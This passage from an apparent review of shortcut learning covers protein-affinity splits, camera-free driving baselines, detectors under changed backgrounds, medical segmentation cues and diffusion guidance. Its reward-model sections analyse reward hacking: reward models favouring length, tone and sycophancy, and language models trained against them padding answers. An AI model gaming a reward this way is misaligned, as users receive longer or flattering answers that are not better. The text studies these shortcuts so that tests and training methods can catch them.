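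The models do learn more than how to recognize familiar proteins. In *The Impact of Protein Structure and Sequence Similarity*, a random forest trained without the 68% of training proteins most similar to the test set still outperformed the best of 16 classical formulas. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), which introduced an earlier repaired split, found that models retrained on it did better on a fully independent dataset. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that several published models usually lose 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation on that split, which is substantial but leaves a good deal of real predictive ability.

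### Driving without a camera

Many researchers train driving models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The model receives camera images, and often the car's speed and acceleration, and predicts the car's positions over the next three seconds. Its main score is the average distance between these positions and the path the human driver took. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the model's predictions don't affect the rest of the recording.

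Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received no images. Its inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known camera-based models, VAD and UniAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed:

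| Model | Camera | Own motion in planner | Average distance | Collisions | Curb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

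The network that had no view of the road ranked first on the distance measure. The camera models matched it only if they were also given data on the car's motion.

One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Another is that the readings come from a car driven by a person. When a traffic light turns red, the driver brakes, and the model can predict the stop from the falling speed without having detected the light. Li and colleagues had a related concern about AD-MLP, an earlier camera-free network that also received the car's past path. They left that path out of Ego-MLP because a human driver, not the model, had produced it.

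The researchers then checked whether VAD itself made little use of its camera images. When they replaced every image with a blank one, its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Blank images look nothing like the training data, so an increase this small means that VAD used the images very little on this benchmark.

They also falsified the speed reading. The average distance rose to 6.16 metres when the reading was zero and to 3.19 metres, about half that, when it was half the true speed. VAD evidently scales its path almost in proportion to the reading. Li and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a safety risk, but that seems less clear than the result with blank images, because a planner should take its speed from the speedometer, and a car really going half as fast would cover about half the distance.

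To address this, Li and colleagues left the data unchanged and added a score, the curb collision rate, which measures how often the predicted path crosses the edge of the road. The last column of the table shows that UniAD does best on this score and that Ego-MLP does worse than both camera models that also receive the car's motion. But a new score can have its own shortcut. VAD achieved its lowest curb collision rate, 1.23%, when its speed reading was zero, because a stationary car rarely hits a curb.

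The older collision score was also open to manipulation. UniAD normally includes a final step that bends the path away from other vehicles. In a version whose planner did not use the car's motion, this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased curb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

Scoring each type of drive separately is another partial fix. When Li and colleagues taught a simple camera model to recognise road layout, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the overall rate didn't show this improvement in the cases where a driver needs to look at the road.

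A closed-loop test, in which the model's choices move the car and so affect the next images and speed readings, would address the problem more directly. If the model doesn't brake for a red light, its speed stays constant and provides no cue to brake. Such tests mostly need a simulator, and Li and colleagues point out that simulated images and road users still differ from real ones. A closed-loop result may therefore partly measure how well a model performs in the simulator rather than on real roads.

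### Reward models and the length of an answer

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use it to train language models, because asking people to judge every answer would be too slow. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the usual loss is

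−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher reward. Only the difference between two rewards counts, so there is no true number to compare a reward with. Testers instead count the pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward.

A reward model can reduce this loss by scoring longer answers higher, without understanding them. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs. A model given only which answer was longer would minimize the loss by scoring that answer ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 higher than the other, and it would predict the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs from the same source.

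In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained language models with a reward based only on the length of the answer. This reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary reward models had brought. The length-only reward is an extreme form of partial-input baseline because it used none of the answer's content.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat length as one of several such cues, along with tone and sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They propose a training method, PRISM, that changes the loss in two ways. It requires a slightly larger difference in reward when the two answers are alike in length, tone and so on, so that training puts more emphasis on pairs where these cues cannot explain the preference. It also adds a penalty,

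Σ (correlation between the reward and cue j)²,

where the sum runs over the cues and the correlation is over a batch of training answers.

One benchmark for the result is RM-Bench, which works like a set of paired edits. Each prompt has a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and both exist in plainer and more elaborate styles. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Easy pairs are thus aligned cases and hard pairs are conflicting ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. These are four of the thirteen models that Ye and colleagues compare, with the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly:

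| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (Qwen2-7B) | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1-8B) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| URM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

On the hard pairs, ten of the thirteen models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so for these ten a polished style outweighed correctness more often than not. All thirteen are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger reward models may do better.

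PRISM has the highest average of the thirteen, but the gap between its easy and hard scores is slightly larger than Skywork's. It improved the easy and normal scores by 1.6 points each and the hard score by only 0.3. Ye and colleagues also found that PRISM's rewards have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on the same benchmark, whereas an ordinarily trained reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. This is hard to reconcile with PRISM's larger gap.

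There are at least two possible explanations. RM-Bench also varies formatting, such as headings and lists, which PRISM does not measure. A correlation across answers to many different prompts can also be near zero even if the model gives a higher score to the more elaborate of two answers to the same prompt. Comparing easy and hard pairs is the better test, because the language model's training also depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

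### Why a shortcut in a reward model grows

An error in a binding estimate stays in that estimate. An error in a reward model becomes something for the language model to aim at. Training looks for the language model π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the language model before this training, KL measures how far π has moved away from it, and β sets the price of moving. The solution to this problem is known:

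π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing by β turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each word, and two equally good answers differ by 50 words, so the longer one scores 0.5 higher. In a pairwise comparison, this would be a mild bias, because the reward model would assign the longer answer a σ(0.5) ≈ 62% probability of being preferred instead of 50%. But a language model trained against this reward with β = 0.1 would produce the longer answer e⁵ ≈ 148 times as often as the shorter one, if it produced both equally often before training.

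Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Ye and colleagues did this with eight answers. If answer lengths were normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and longer answers always got higher rewards, the chosen answers would average about 442 words.

A test of a reward model should therefore include answers from a language model trained with it. Ye and colleagues compared language models trained with different reward models by how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4's, with and without a correction for length. They report higher win rates for PRISM, with answers of moderate length. The correction matters because a judge that also prefers long answers would otherwise count the shortcut as an improvement.

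### When speed and length are legitimate evidence

A feature that a model uses as a shortcut can also be relevant to the correct output, so a repair that tries to make the model ignore it can go too far. A driver should know how fast the car is going, a thorough answer is often longer than a careless one, and large molecules can bind more tightly because they touch the protein in more places. PRISM's list of cues includes a score for helpfulness, which is much of what a reward model should measure. Durant and colleagues accept that learned bias can be useful as long as people apply a model to the kind of data it was trained on.

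The objection is strongest for binding affinity. A laboratory working on a protein family with hundreds of known structures can reasonably use what a model has memorized about that family. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* found that further training on even 25 structures from an unseen cluster raised the average correlation of GEMS from 0.470 to 0.537. But what the model has memorized helps little with a new family, and companies often look for drugs against little-studied proteins.

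The objection is weaker for driving and reward models, because using the model breaks the association that made the cue informative. A car's speed indicated what lay ahead while a person was reacting to the road, but once the model is in control, the speed reflects the model's own earlier decisions. Similarly, length went with quality when the people or models writing the answers were not trying to make them long. A language model rewarded for length can add words without adding content, and longer answers are then no longer better.

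PDBbind and nuScenes each supply both the training data and the usual test data, so a cue that helps in training helps about as much in the test. The same happens if a developer tests a reward model on pairs held back from its own training data, whereas in the hard pairs in RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the favoured style. For proteins, a tester can hold out whole families, because the cue is which family a protein belongs to. Speed and length can't be held out this way, since every drive has a speed and every answer has a length. The tester has to create cases in which the cue is not enough, such as two scenes with the same speed but a pedestrian in only one of them, or a short correct answer beside a long wrong one. To avoid penalising legitimate use of length, the test also needs cases where a longer answer should earn a higher reward because the extra text supplies something the user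 asked for.

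## Object detection: changing the scene and keeping the object

A tester can cut an object out of a photograph and put it in another scene, but can't remove the speed from a drive or the length from an answer. If a detector then misses an object that it found before, the new surroundings seem to be responsible. Changing only the surroundings is difficult, and most of the tests that researchers built before 2026 failed to do it because they also altered the objects or their outlines.

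### Earlier tests and what else they changed

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it across the picture. A strong detector missed the elephant in some positions and labeled it a chair in another. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and its label for a chair changed to "couch".

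Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated this with 29 images. In 20.6% of the positions, the pasted object changed the detector's output for at least one of the original objects. When the pasted object did not cover any of them, this happened in only 4.5% of positions, so most of the changes came from hiding parts of other objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that pasting creates abrupt edges, which may not have appeared in the detector's training data. The output changed even when they copied an object within its own photograph, where it suited the scene.

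The researchers favour the explanation that a detector computes features over rectangular regions, which mixes in pixels from outside the object. In one photograph, a detector mistook a partly visible cat for a zebra. It recognised the cat after the researchers blanked out everything else, but labelled it a dog when they added random noise outside the cat's box. A detector can therefore fail when an unfamiliar object is nearby, even if it has learned no link between objects and scenes.

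*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) used pasting on a larger scale, with 106,036 images that include animals indoors, refrigerators outdoors and objects at two to five times their normal size. But its main score measures how well a system identifies the out-of-context object, not how many objects an ordinary detector misses.

Removing an object avoids the outline that pasting one in can leave. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time and used a second network to fill the gap. They then tested a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, on the edited images. Erasing a car noticeably changed which pixels the model labeled as road in 21% of cases and as sidewalk in 22%. Each class was sensitive to the removal of only a few particular objects, which suggests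 that flaws in the filling were not the main cause of the changes.

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs. The overlap between the predicted and the true sidewalk was 0.67 in 258 photographs with cars and 0.40 in 149 without. Editing flaws can't affect this comparison, but places without cars may differ from other streets in many other ways. For example, their footpaths may look less like sidewalks.

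Two other benchmarks use only unedited images. GlobalWheat, one of the ten datasets that Koh and colleagues assembled, has overhead photographs of wheat fields in 12 countries. The detector has to find each wheat head, and the test countries do not appear in training. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) lists what varies between photography sessions: the genetic type of the wheat, the look of the heads, growing conditions, background, light and photographic procedure. A low score shows that the detector works badly in the test countries, but not whether the background is the cause.

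Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected the 6,782 images of *COCO-O* from the internet. They show everyday objects in six settings or styles, which the researchers ordered by how much detail the objects keep. The AP of Faster R-CNN, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37.4 on ordinary photographs and much lower on all six:

| Bad weather | Paintings | Handmade objects | Cartoons | Tattoos | Sketches |
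|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 |

The less detail the objects keep, the lower the scores. This suggests that much of the drop comes from the objects' appearance and not from their surroundings.

### How ContextShift changes the scene

Zlotnikov and colleagues wanted to vary the surroundings while leaving the object's appearance alone. They started with 4,952 photographs from COCO, a standard dataset with 80 classes of everyday object, and edited them in three ways:

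- Geometric edits move, rotate, shrink or enlarge one object within its own photograph. A network trained to remove objects fills the hole it leaves.
- Plain backgrounds replace everything except the labelled objects with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise.
- Natural backgrounds place the object in a photograph from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 kinds of scene.

The benchmark's 131,885 samples consist of geometric edits, plain backgrounds and about 24,000 unedited copies for comparison. The software creates the natural backgrounds during the test. For the main experiment, Zlotnikov and colleagues chose 1,079 photographs with a single labelled object and put each object on 30 backgrounds, making 32,370 composites. They left out food and small accessories. To make the composites less jarring, they trimmed and softened the object's outline, blurred it slightly and adjusted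 its brightness by up to 15%.

They also needed a way to rank backgrounds from unusual to typical for each object. They ran a separate detector over about 1.8 million Places365 photographs and counted which objects appeared in which scenes. From these counts they computed the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of an object o and a scene s:

NPMI(o, s) = log₂[P(o, s) / (P(o) · P(s))] / (−log₂ P(o, s)),

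where P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(s) the share that show the scene, and P(o, s) the share with both. The fraction inside the first logarithm compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Dividing by −log₂ P(o, s) keeps the result between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the object and the scene occur only together, 0 if they are unrelated, and it approaches −1 as their joint appearances become vanishingly rare.

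For example, suppose 5% of photographs contain a certain object, 1% show a certain scene, and 0.4% have both. If the two were independent, 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the photographs would have both, so the real share is eight times as high. The numerator is log₂ 8 = 3, the denominator is −log₂ 0.004 ≈ 7.97, and the NPMI is about 0.38. In the actual data, pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

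NPMI measures how often things occur together, not how realistic a composite looks, so a pizza pasted near the ceiling of a pizzeria would still score 0.87.

### How five detectors did

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors of different designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. YOLO26M does everything in one fast pass, and the other three are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. The table gives the results on natural backgrounds compared with the original photographs, counting only reports with a confidence of at least 0.25:

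| Detector | AP kept | Missed objects | False positives | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% |
| YOLO26M | 93% | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% |

All five detectors missed more objects and produced fewer false positives, so they made fewer detections overall. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this prediction suppression.

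The other edits gave milder results in most cases. These are averages over the five detectors. The geometric rows count only the edited object, and the plain-background rows count every labelled object:

| Edit | AP kept | Missed objects | False positives | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 57% | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |
| Shrinking | 81% | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Enlarging | 105% | −8.5% | +4.7% | +4.6% |
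| Blurry noise | 82% | +32.4% | −52.2% | −27.6% |
| Smooth gradient | 91% | +19.6% | −36.8% | −17.2% |
| Solid colour | 95% | +13.3% | −41.4% | −15.8% |

Rotation lowered AP the most, but it is poor evidence about context because a bus standing on its end looks different from every bus in the training data, whatever is behind it. Shrinking an object also changes its appearance by removing detail. Moving it sideways is the only geometric edit that leaves its appearance unchanged, and the detectors kept 94% of their AP after that edit. The change in missed objects ranged from almost none for YOLO26M to an increase of 41% for Faster R-CNN.

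Replacing the background with a solid colour removes the scene entirely, yet the detectors missed only 13% more objects, and YOLO26M missed slightly fewer. This does not show that they can do without context, because the other labelled objects stayed in place (a keyboard still had its monitor next to it) and objects stand out more clearly against a plain background.

### Why average precision hides the missed objects

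An invented example shows how Faster R-CNN could keep most of its AP while missing many more objects. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 objects and makes 10 false detections. On new backgrounds, it finds 85 and makes 3 false detections. The number of missed objects has tripled, from 5 to 15.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that precision is the same at every level of recall the detector reaches. AP is then precision times recall:

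- Before: (95/105) × 0.95 ≈ 0.86
- After: (85/88) × 0.85 ≈ 0.82

The detector kept about 96% of its AP for two reasons. The share of objects it found, which AP depends on, fell by only about a tenth. Its remaining detections were also more often correct, which made up for part of the loss.

The example also shows how a percentage increase in misses can exaggerate the effect of an edit. A tripling of misses sounds worse than a loss of 10 objects in 100, and the same loss is a larger percentage increase for a detector that missed fewer objects to begin with. A tester should report the miss rate before and after the edit.

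Miss counts can nevertheless distinguish detectors that lose similar shares of their AP. On COCO-O, all five detectors lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their AP. Zlotnikov and colleagues also ran a version of the natural-background test with all 4,952 photographs, following one randomly chosen object in each. In that version, the number of missed objects rose by 23.5% for YOLO26M and by 71.8% for Faster R-CNN.

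### Missing candidates or low confidence

A detector can miss an object because it places a box on the object but gives that box too little confidence, or because it never places a usable box there. Lowering the confidence threshold can recover the object only in the first case.

Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore counted the objects that had at least one candidate, meaning a box that overlapped the object by 0.5 or more and had a confidence of at least 0.01. For objects with a candidate both before and after the edit, they also compared the highest confidence. They divided the cases into five equal groups by NPMI:

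| NPMI of object and scene | Objects with a candidate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible scenes, the detector no longer produced candidate detections for many objects. The candidates that remained had nearly the same confidence as before. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missed objects.

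The two columns overlap more than they seem to, because some loss of confidence appears in the table as a loss of candidates. An object whose best box fell from a confidence of 0.30 to 0.005 counts as having no candidate and drops out of the average in the last column. But if many boxes had faded gradually, one would expect a build-up of objects at intermediate confidence, and Zlotnikov and colleagues found none. The distinction between lost confidence and lost candidates makes little difference to a user, since a threshold below 0.01 would produce a very large number of false detections.

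The pattern also depends on the edit. Blurry noise reduced both the number of candidates (by 8.4%) and the detectors' confidence (by 6.3%).

### Is the unusual scene to blame?

The detectors did best in the middle of the NPMI scale, where object and scene were close to unrelated. A detector that relied on the usual scene should do best where the scene fits the object most closely. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn to associate familiar scenes with a narrow range of conditions, such as the lighting and the object's size and position, and that a pasted object falls outside that range. This is possible, but the design of the test could also produce the peak.

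Because the new backgrounds contain no detectable objects, highly compatible scenes are often strange, such as a kitchen with no oven, sink or refrigerator. The absence of the objects that normally accompany the scene may affect the detector.

An object's NPMI also depends on how common the object is. If an object appears in every photograph of a scene, the formula reduces to log P(o) / log P(s). For a scene that makes up 1/365 of the photographs, an object found in 40% of all photographs can reach at most 0.16, while one found in 1% can reach 0.78. Only less common objects can score near the top of the scale, and these may be harder to detect for other reasons.

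Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other rankings. One used the plain frequency with which object and scene occur together. The other compared the spelling of their names, which has nothing to do with images, so its groups are in effect random. The changes in missed objects were very different:

| Detector | Ranked by frequency | Ranked by spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | −2.2% | +40.0% |
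| D-FINE | −11.0% | +62.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | +19.0% | +125.8% |
| RF-DETR | +23.0% | +94.8% |
| YOLO26M | −14.9% | +70.7% |

With the frequency ranking, AP rose quickly as the scene became more typical and then levelled off, with no decline at the top. This is much closer to what we would expect if the detectors relied on the usual scene, so the peak in the middle found with NPMI may be an artifact of that measure. With the spelling ranking, the curves were flat, but all five detectors still missed many more objects, which shows that an arbitrary new background impairs detection.

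The rise of 90% to 227% in missed objects is therefore an average along the NPMI scale, not a fixed property of the detectors. This average gives a stretch of the scale with few cases as much weight as an equally long stretch with many. In the candidate analysis, the most compatible fifth of the cases covers more than 60% of the scale.

The total number of reports fell by between 31% and 44% under all three rankings. This is the most stable result, but it is weak evidence of missed objects. The original photographs contain many things that a detector can mistake for an object and the new backgrounds contain few, so even a detector that ignored context would make fewer false reports on the new backgrounds.

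Two checks address whether pasting caused the losses. In the first, Zlotnikov and colleagues made the composites in five ways, from raw cutting and pasting to heavy smoothing. The relation between compatibility and performance kept the same shape across all five, so it does not depend on one kind of edge. But all five involve pasting, and none is a control that puts the object back into a scene like its own.

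Comparing the composites with each other partly separates the effect of the scene from the effect of pasting. The share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5% in the least compatible scenes and 3.6% in the middle group, although the objects in both groups were pasted in the same way. Pasting alone cannot explain this difference, so it is the study's best evidence that the scene matters.

For the second check, the researchers labelled the scene in each original, unedited photograph and ranked all the objects by how well they fitted their scenes. In the least compatible fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle fifth, and the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects. In the most compatible fifth, AP was also lower than in the middle fifth, by 6% to 14%, and the detectors missed 8% to 23% more objects.

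Pasting can't be the cause here, but the five groups contain different objects. The objects in unlikely scenes may be smaller or more often hidden, and the top of the scale again excludes the most common classes. Comparing objects of the same class and similar size would be a clearer test.

It is unclear how many of the lost objects a detector should have found without their scene. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against dismissing links between objects and backgrounds as spurious, because they often help recognition. ContextShift does not sort objects by whether a person could name them from the cut-out alone, so its miss counts combine clear failures with excusable ones.

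### Training on edited images

Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested whether training on edited images would improve detection. They retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, with or without about 11,000 edited ones, and tested it on 990 other photographs. Adding images with natural backgrounds or any of the four geometric edits raised AP on unedited photographs by 1.1 to 2.6 points from a baseline of 87.7, and reduced missed objects by 8.9% to 21.1%.

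The higher AP and the drop in missed objects are probably the same improvement measured twice, because AP (as a fraction of 1) and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1 for every model in the comparison. The retrained models also made 22% to 36% more reports, far more than the rise in objects found would explain. The researchers don't give the false positives for this comparison, so some of the improvement may come simply from reporting more.

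Training on an edit helped most with that same edit. Training on rotated objects raised the share of AP that the model kept under rotation from 59% to 82%, but training on natural backgrounds raised the share kept on those backgrounds only from 35% to 39%. The 35% is puzzling because the released version of YOLO26M had kept 93% on natural backgrounds.

Training on natural backgrounds gives an advantage of less than one point over ordinary training on four other edits, with averages of 88.0% and 87.2%. Zlotnikov and colleagues report that it transfers best to other edits, with an advantage of 11.3 points, but their average for ordinary training also includes natural backgrounds, by far the hardest test.

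### Keeping the scene and removing the object

A detector that relies on context may also report an object that is not there. ContextShift can hardly reveal this, because every composite contains the object. A test can instead erase the object and keep the scene. Shetty and colleagues did this with an image classifier on COCO, and compared its score for the erased object with its score for the same object when something else nearby was erased. In 34% of cases, the classifier gave at least one picture that still contained the object a lower score than the picture without it. For computer mice the figure was over 90%, although the classifier had a good AP of 0.88 for mice.

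*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector by using software to replace a seal with plausible ice. The detector then reported nothing in 36 of 44 images, which is good evidence that it mostly responds to seals and not to ice.

Detections persisted in the other eight images. The study reports their average confidence as 0.108, compared with 0.696 before the edit, but 0.108 is consistent with an average over all 44 images that counts the 36 without detections as zero. If so, the eight remaining detections had an average confidence of about 0.6. Some may have been of other seals in the same images, which a tester would need to rule out before attributing the detections to the ice.

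### Segmentation: when the output is a mask

A segmentation model outputs a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. The model can use a shortcut cue to decide whether to mark anything, and then fail to mark tissue when the cue is absent. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) argue that false positives are the only errors made unlikely by the fact that a model can hardly trace an organ's outline without looking at it.

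Their first example is ultrasound during pregnancy. When examiners save an image, they usually add text and small measuring marks called calipers. A model trained on saved images can use these marks to recognise what is in the picture, but during a live scan there are none. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 3,775 saved images and measured its masks with the Dice score,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

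where A is the predicted mask, B the true one and |A| the number of pixels in A. Identical masks score 1, or 100%, and masks with no pixels in common score 0.

They first erased the marks from the test images with software. Dice fell in all four views of the body, but the erasing could have left traces that confused the model. Recordings of 110 real examinations provided a cleaner test. The examiner had frozen the picture and then added the marks, so the first and last frames showed the same tissue and differed only in the marks. Here the researchers used Dice to compare the model's two masks with each other:

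| View | Dice with marks | Dice after erasing | Agreement between frames | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% | 98.4% |
| Abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Femur | 93.8% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% | 82.4% | 97.0% |

The recordings effectively provide paired images, with and without the marks that the examiners added as they worked. The original model's masks changed as the marks appeared, and training on images with the marks erased made its masks much more stable. However, this agreement between masks doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that always selected the same wrong area would score 100%.

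In the second example, the cue comes from the network's own processing of the image. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so it would normally have no information about where a pixel is. But such networks commonly add a border of zeros around the image, and the filters respond to it, which lets the network recognise pixels near the edge. Photographs of skin lesions usually have the lesion in the middle, so pixels near the edge are almost always healthy skin in the training data.

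To test for this, Lin and colleagues cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, which often put the lesion at the edge without altering its pixels. They computed Dice separately in bands at increasing distance from the centre. The model trained on whole photographs got worse towards the edge, where it marked almost no pixels as lesion. A model trained on randomly chosen quarters did about equally well everywhere, so the lesions near the edge were not too hard to segment. An overall Dice score on ordinary test photographs would not reveal the fault, because the lesions in those photographs are also in the middle.

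In satellite images, the cue can be neighbouring objects. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that neighbouring buildings usually share the same state, so using the neighbourhood helps on average but hurts when a building differs from its neighbours. A tester can find such cases without editing images by selecting intact buildings in ruined streets and ruined buildings in intact streets.

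The usual scores for masks also combine errors in the outline with errors in the label. According to *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), a model may outline an object coherently but give it the wrong class when the cues around it change. For example, if a model outlines a cow on a beach perfectly but labels it a horse, its overlap score for "cow" is zero, the same as if it had marked nothing. A tester can separate the two errors by measuring overlap without regard to class, then counting how many of the well-outlined objects have the right label.

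## Image and video generation: asking for rare combinations

Testers usually check image and video generators for shortcuts by requesting a combination that is rare in the training data, because a generator that relies on the usual combination will then produce something they did not request. With artificial data, testers can draw the correct outputs and compare them with the generated ones, without needing a person or another model to judge the results.

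### How a diffusion model generates

Most of the generators in these tests are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training repeats three steps:

1. Mix a training image y₀ with random noise ε to get √a · y₀ + √(1 − a) · ε. The number a is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot.
2. Give the network the noisy image, the noise level and the condition X, such as a caption, and let it estimate the noise.
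3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and ε.

The software generates an image by starting with pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of what the network estimates to be noise. The condition influences every step. The training error is an average over the training images, so a combination of conditions that rarely occurs in them has almost no effect on it.

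Developers usually add guidance, which strengthens the pull of the condition. They leave out the condition in some of the training examples, so that the network also learns to estimate noise without it. During generation, the software then uses

estimate without X + s · (estimate with X − estimate without X).

With s = 1, this is just the estimate with X. A larger s exaggerates the difference that the condition makes. For a rare combination, this helps if the network has learned the right difference too weakly, but magnifies the error if it has learned the wrong one.

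### Rare combinations with a known answer

Sakurai and Yamanishi measured both effects on two artificial datasets. In the cluster data, each output is a point on a plane, calculated by adding a class centre, a shift that depends on a numerical attribute, and noise. Class and attribute are strongly linked, so when the attribute is 2, only about 1 example in 3,000 belongs to class 0. A model that had learned the separate effects of class and attribute could still place such a point correctly by adding them. In the spiral data, the attributes determine how far along a spiral the point lies and the class determines how tightly the spiral winds, so their effects multiply. A random projection then maps the result into ten dimensions.

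The researchers trained models on 5,000 examples, requested a combination that is rare among them, and used the sliced Wasserstein distance to compare 300 generated points with 300 points from the true distribution. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. It is easy to compute on a line by sorting both sets and pairing the points in order. For example, 1, 2 and 6 pair with 2, 3 and 4, and the average distance is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33. The sliced version projects both sets onto many lines in different directions and averages the resulting distances. Lower is better, but even two sets of 300 true points would differ slightly, so a tester should also compute the distance between two such sets as a floor.

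The table gives the median distance over 25 training runs:

| Method | Cluster data | Spiral data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Ordinary training with guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| DR-Diff | 0.719 | 3.661 |

Guidance more than doubled the distance on the cluster data and reduced it on the spiral data. Sakurai and Yamanishi attribute the harm to guidance pulling outputs towards regions where training data are common. That may be right, but guidance also distorts outputs even without a spurious correlation. Suppose the correct outputs for some condition follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while outputs in general have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With s = 3, the target distribution under guidance has mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.63, so its mean is too high and its standard deviation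 too small. A tester should therefore also measure the effect of guidance on a common combination, and attribute only the additional harm on the rare one to the link between the conditions.

The weighted training in the table uses the weights w from the earlier discussion of independent control. DR-Diff, the method that Sakurai and Yamanishi propose, avoids starting again. It continues to train the finished model, but replaces the true noise as the training target with

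model's old estimate + w · (true noise − model's old estimate).

For rare combinations, w is above 1, so the target overshoots the true noise and corrects the model more strongly. The proof that this reduces the error requires w below 2, so the researchers capped w at 1.9. A waterbird on land, which had a weight of 10 in the earlier example, would get a weight of only 1.9.

DR-Diff made no real difference on the cluster data. The gap between 0.734 and 0.719 is small compared with the spread among ordinary models, half of which had distances between 0.632 and 0.897. On the spiral data, DR-Diff clearly improved the results and did about as well as weighted training from scratch, with far less additional training. Some of the gain comes from the extra training itself. When the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers between 0 and 1.9, the median distance still fell from 4.570 to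 4.225 in that set of runs.

The examples so far use small networks and points in two or ten dimensions. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and nobody can draw 300 correct samples of "a waterbird in a bamboo forest" from a formula.

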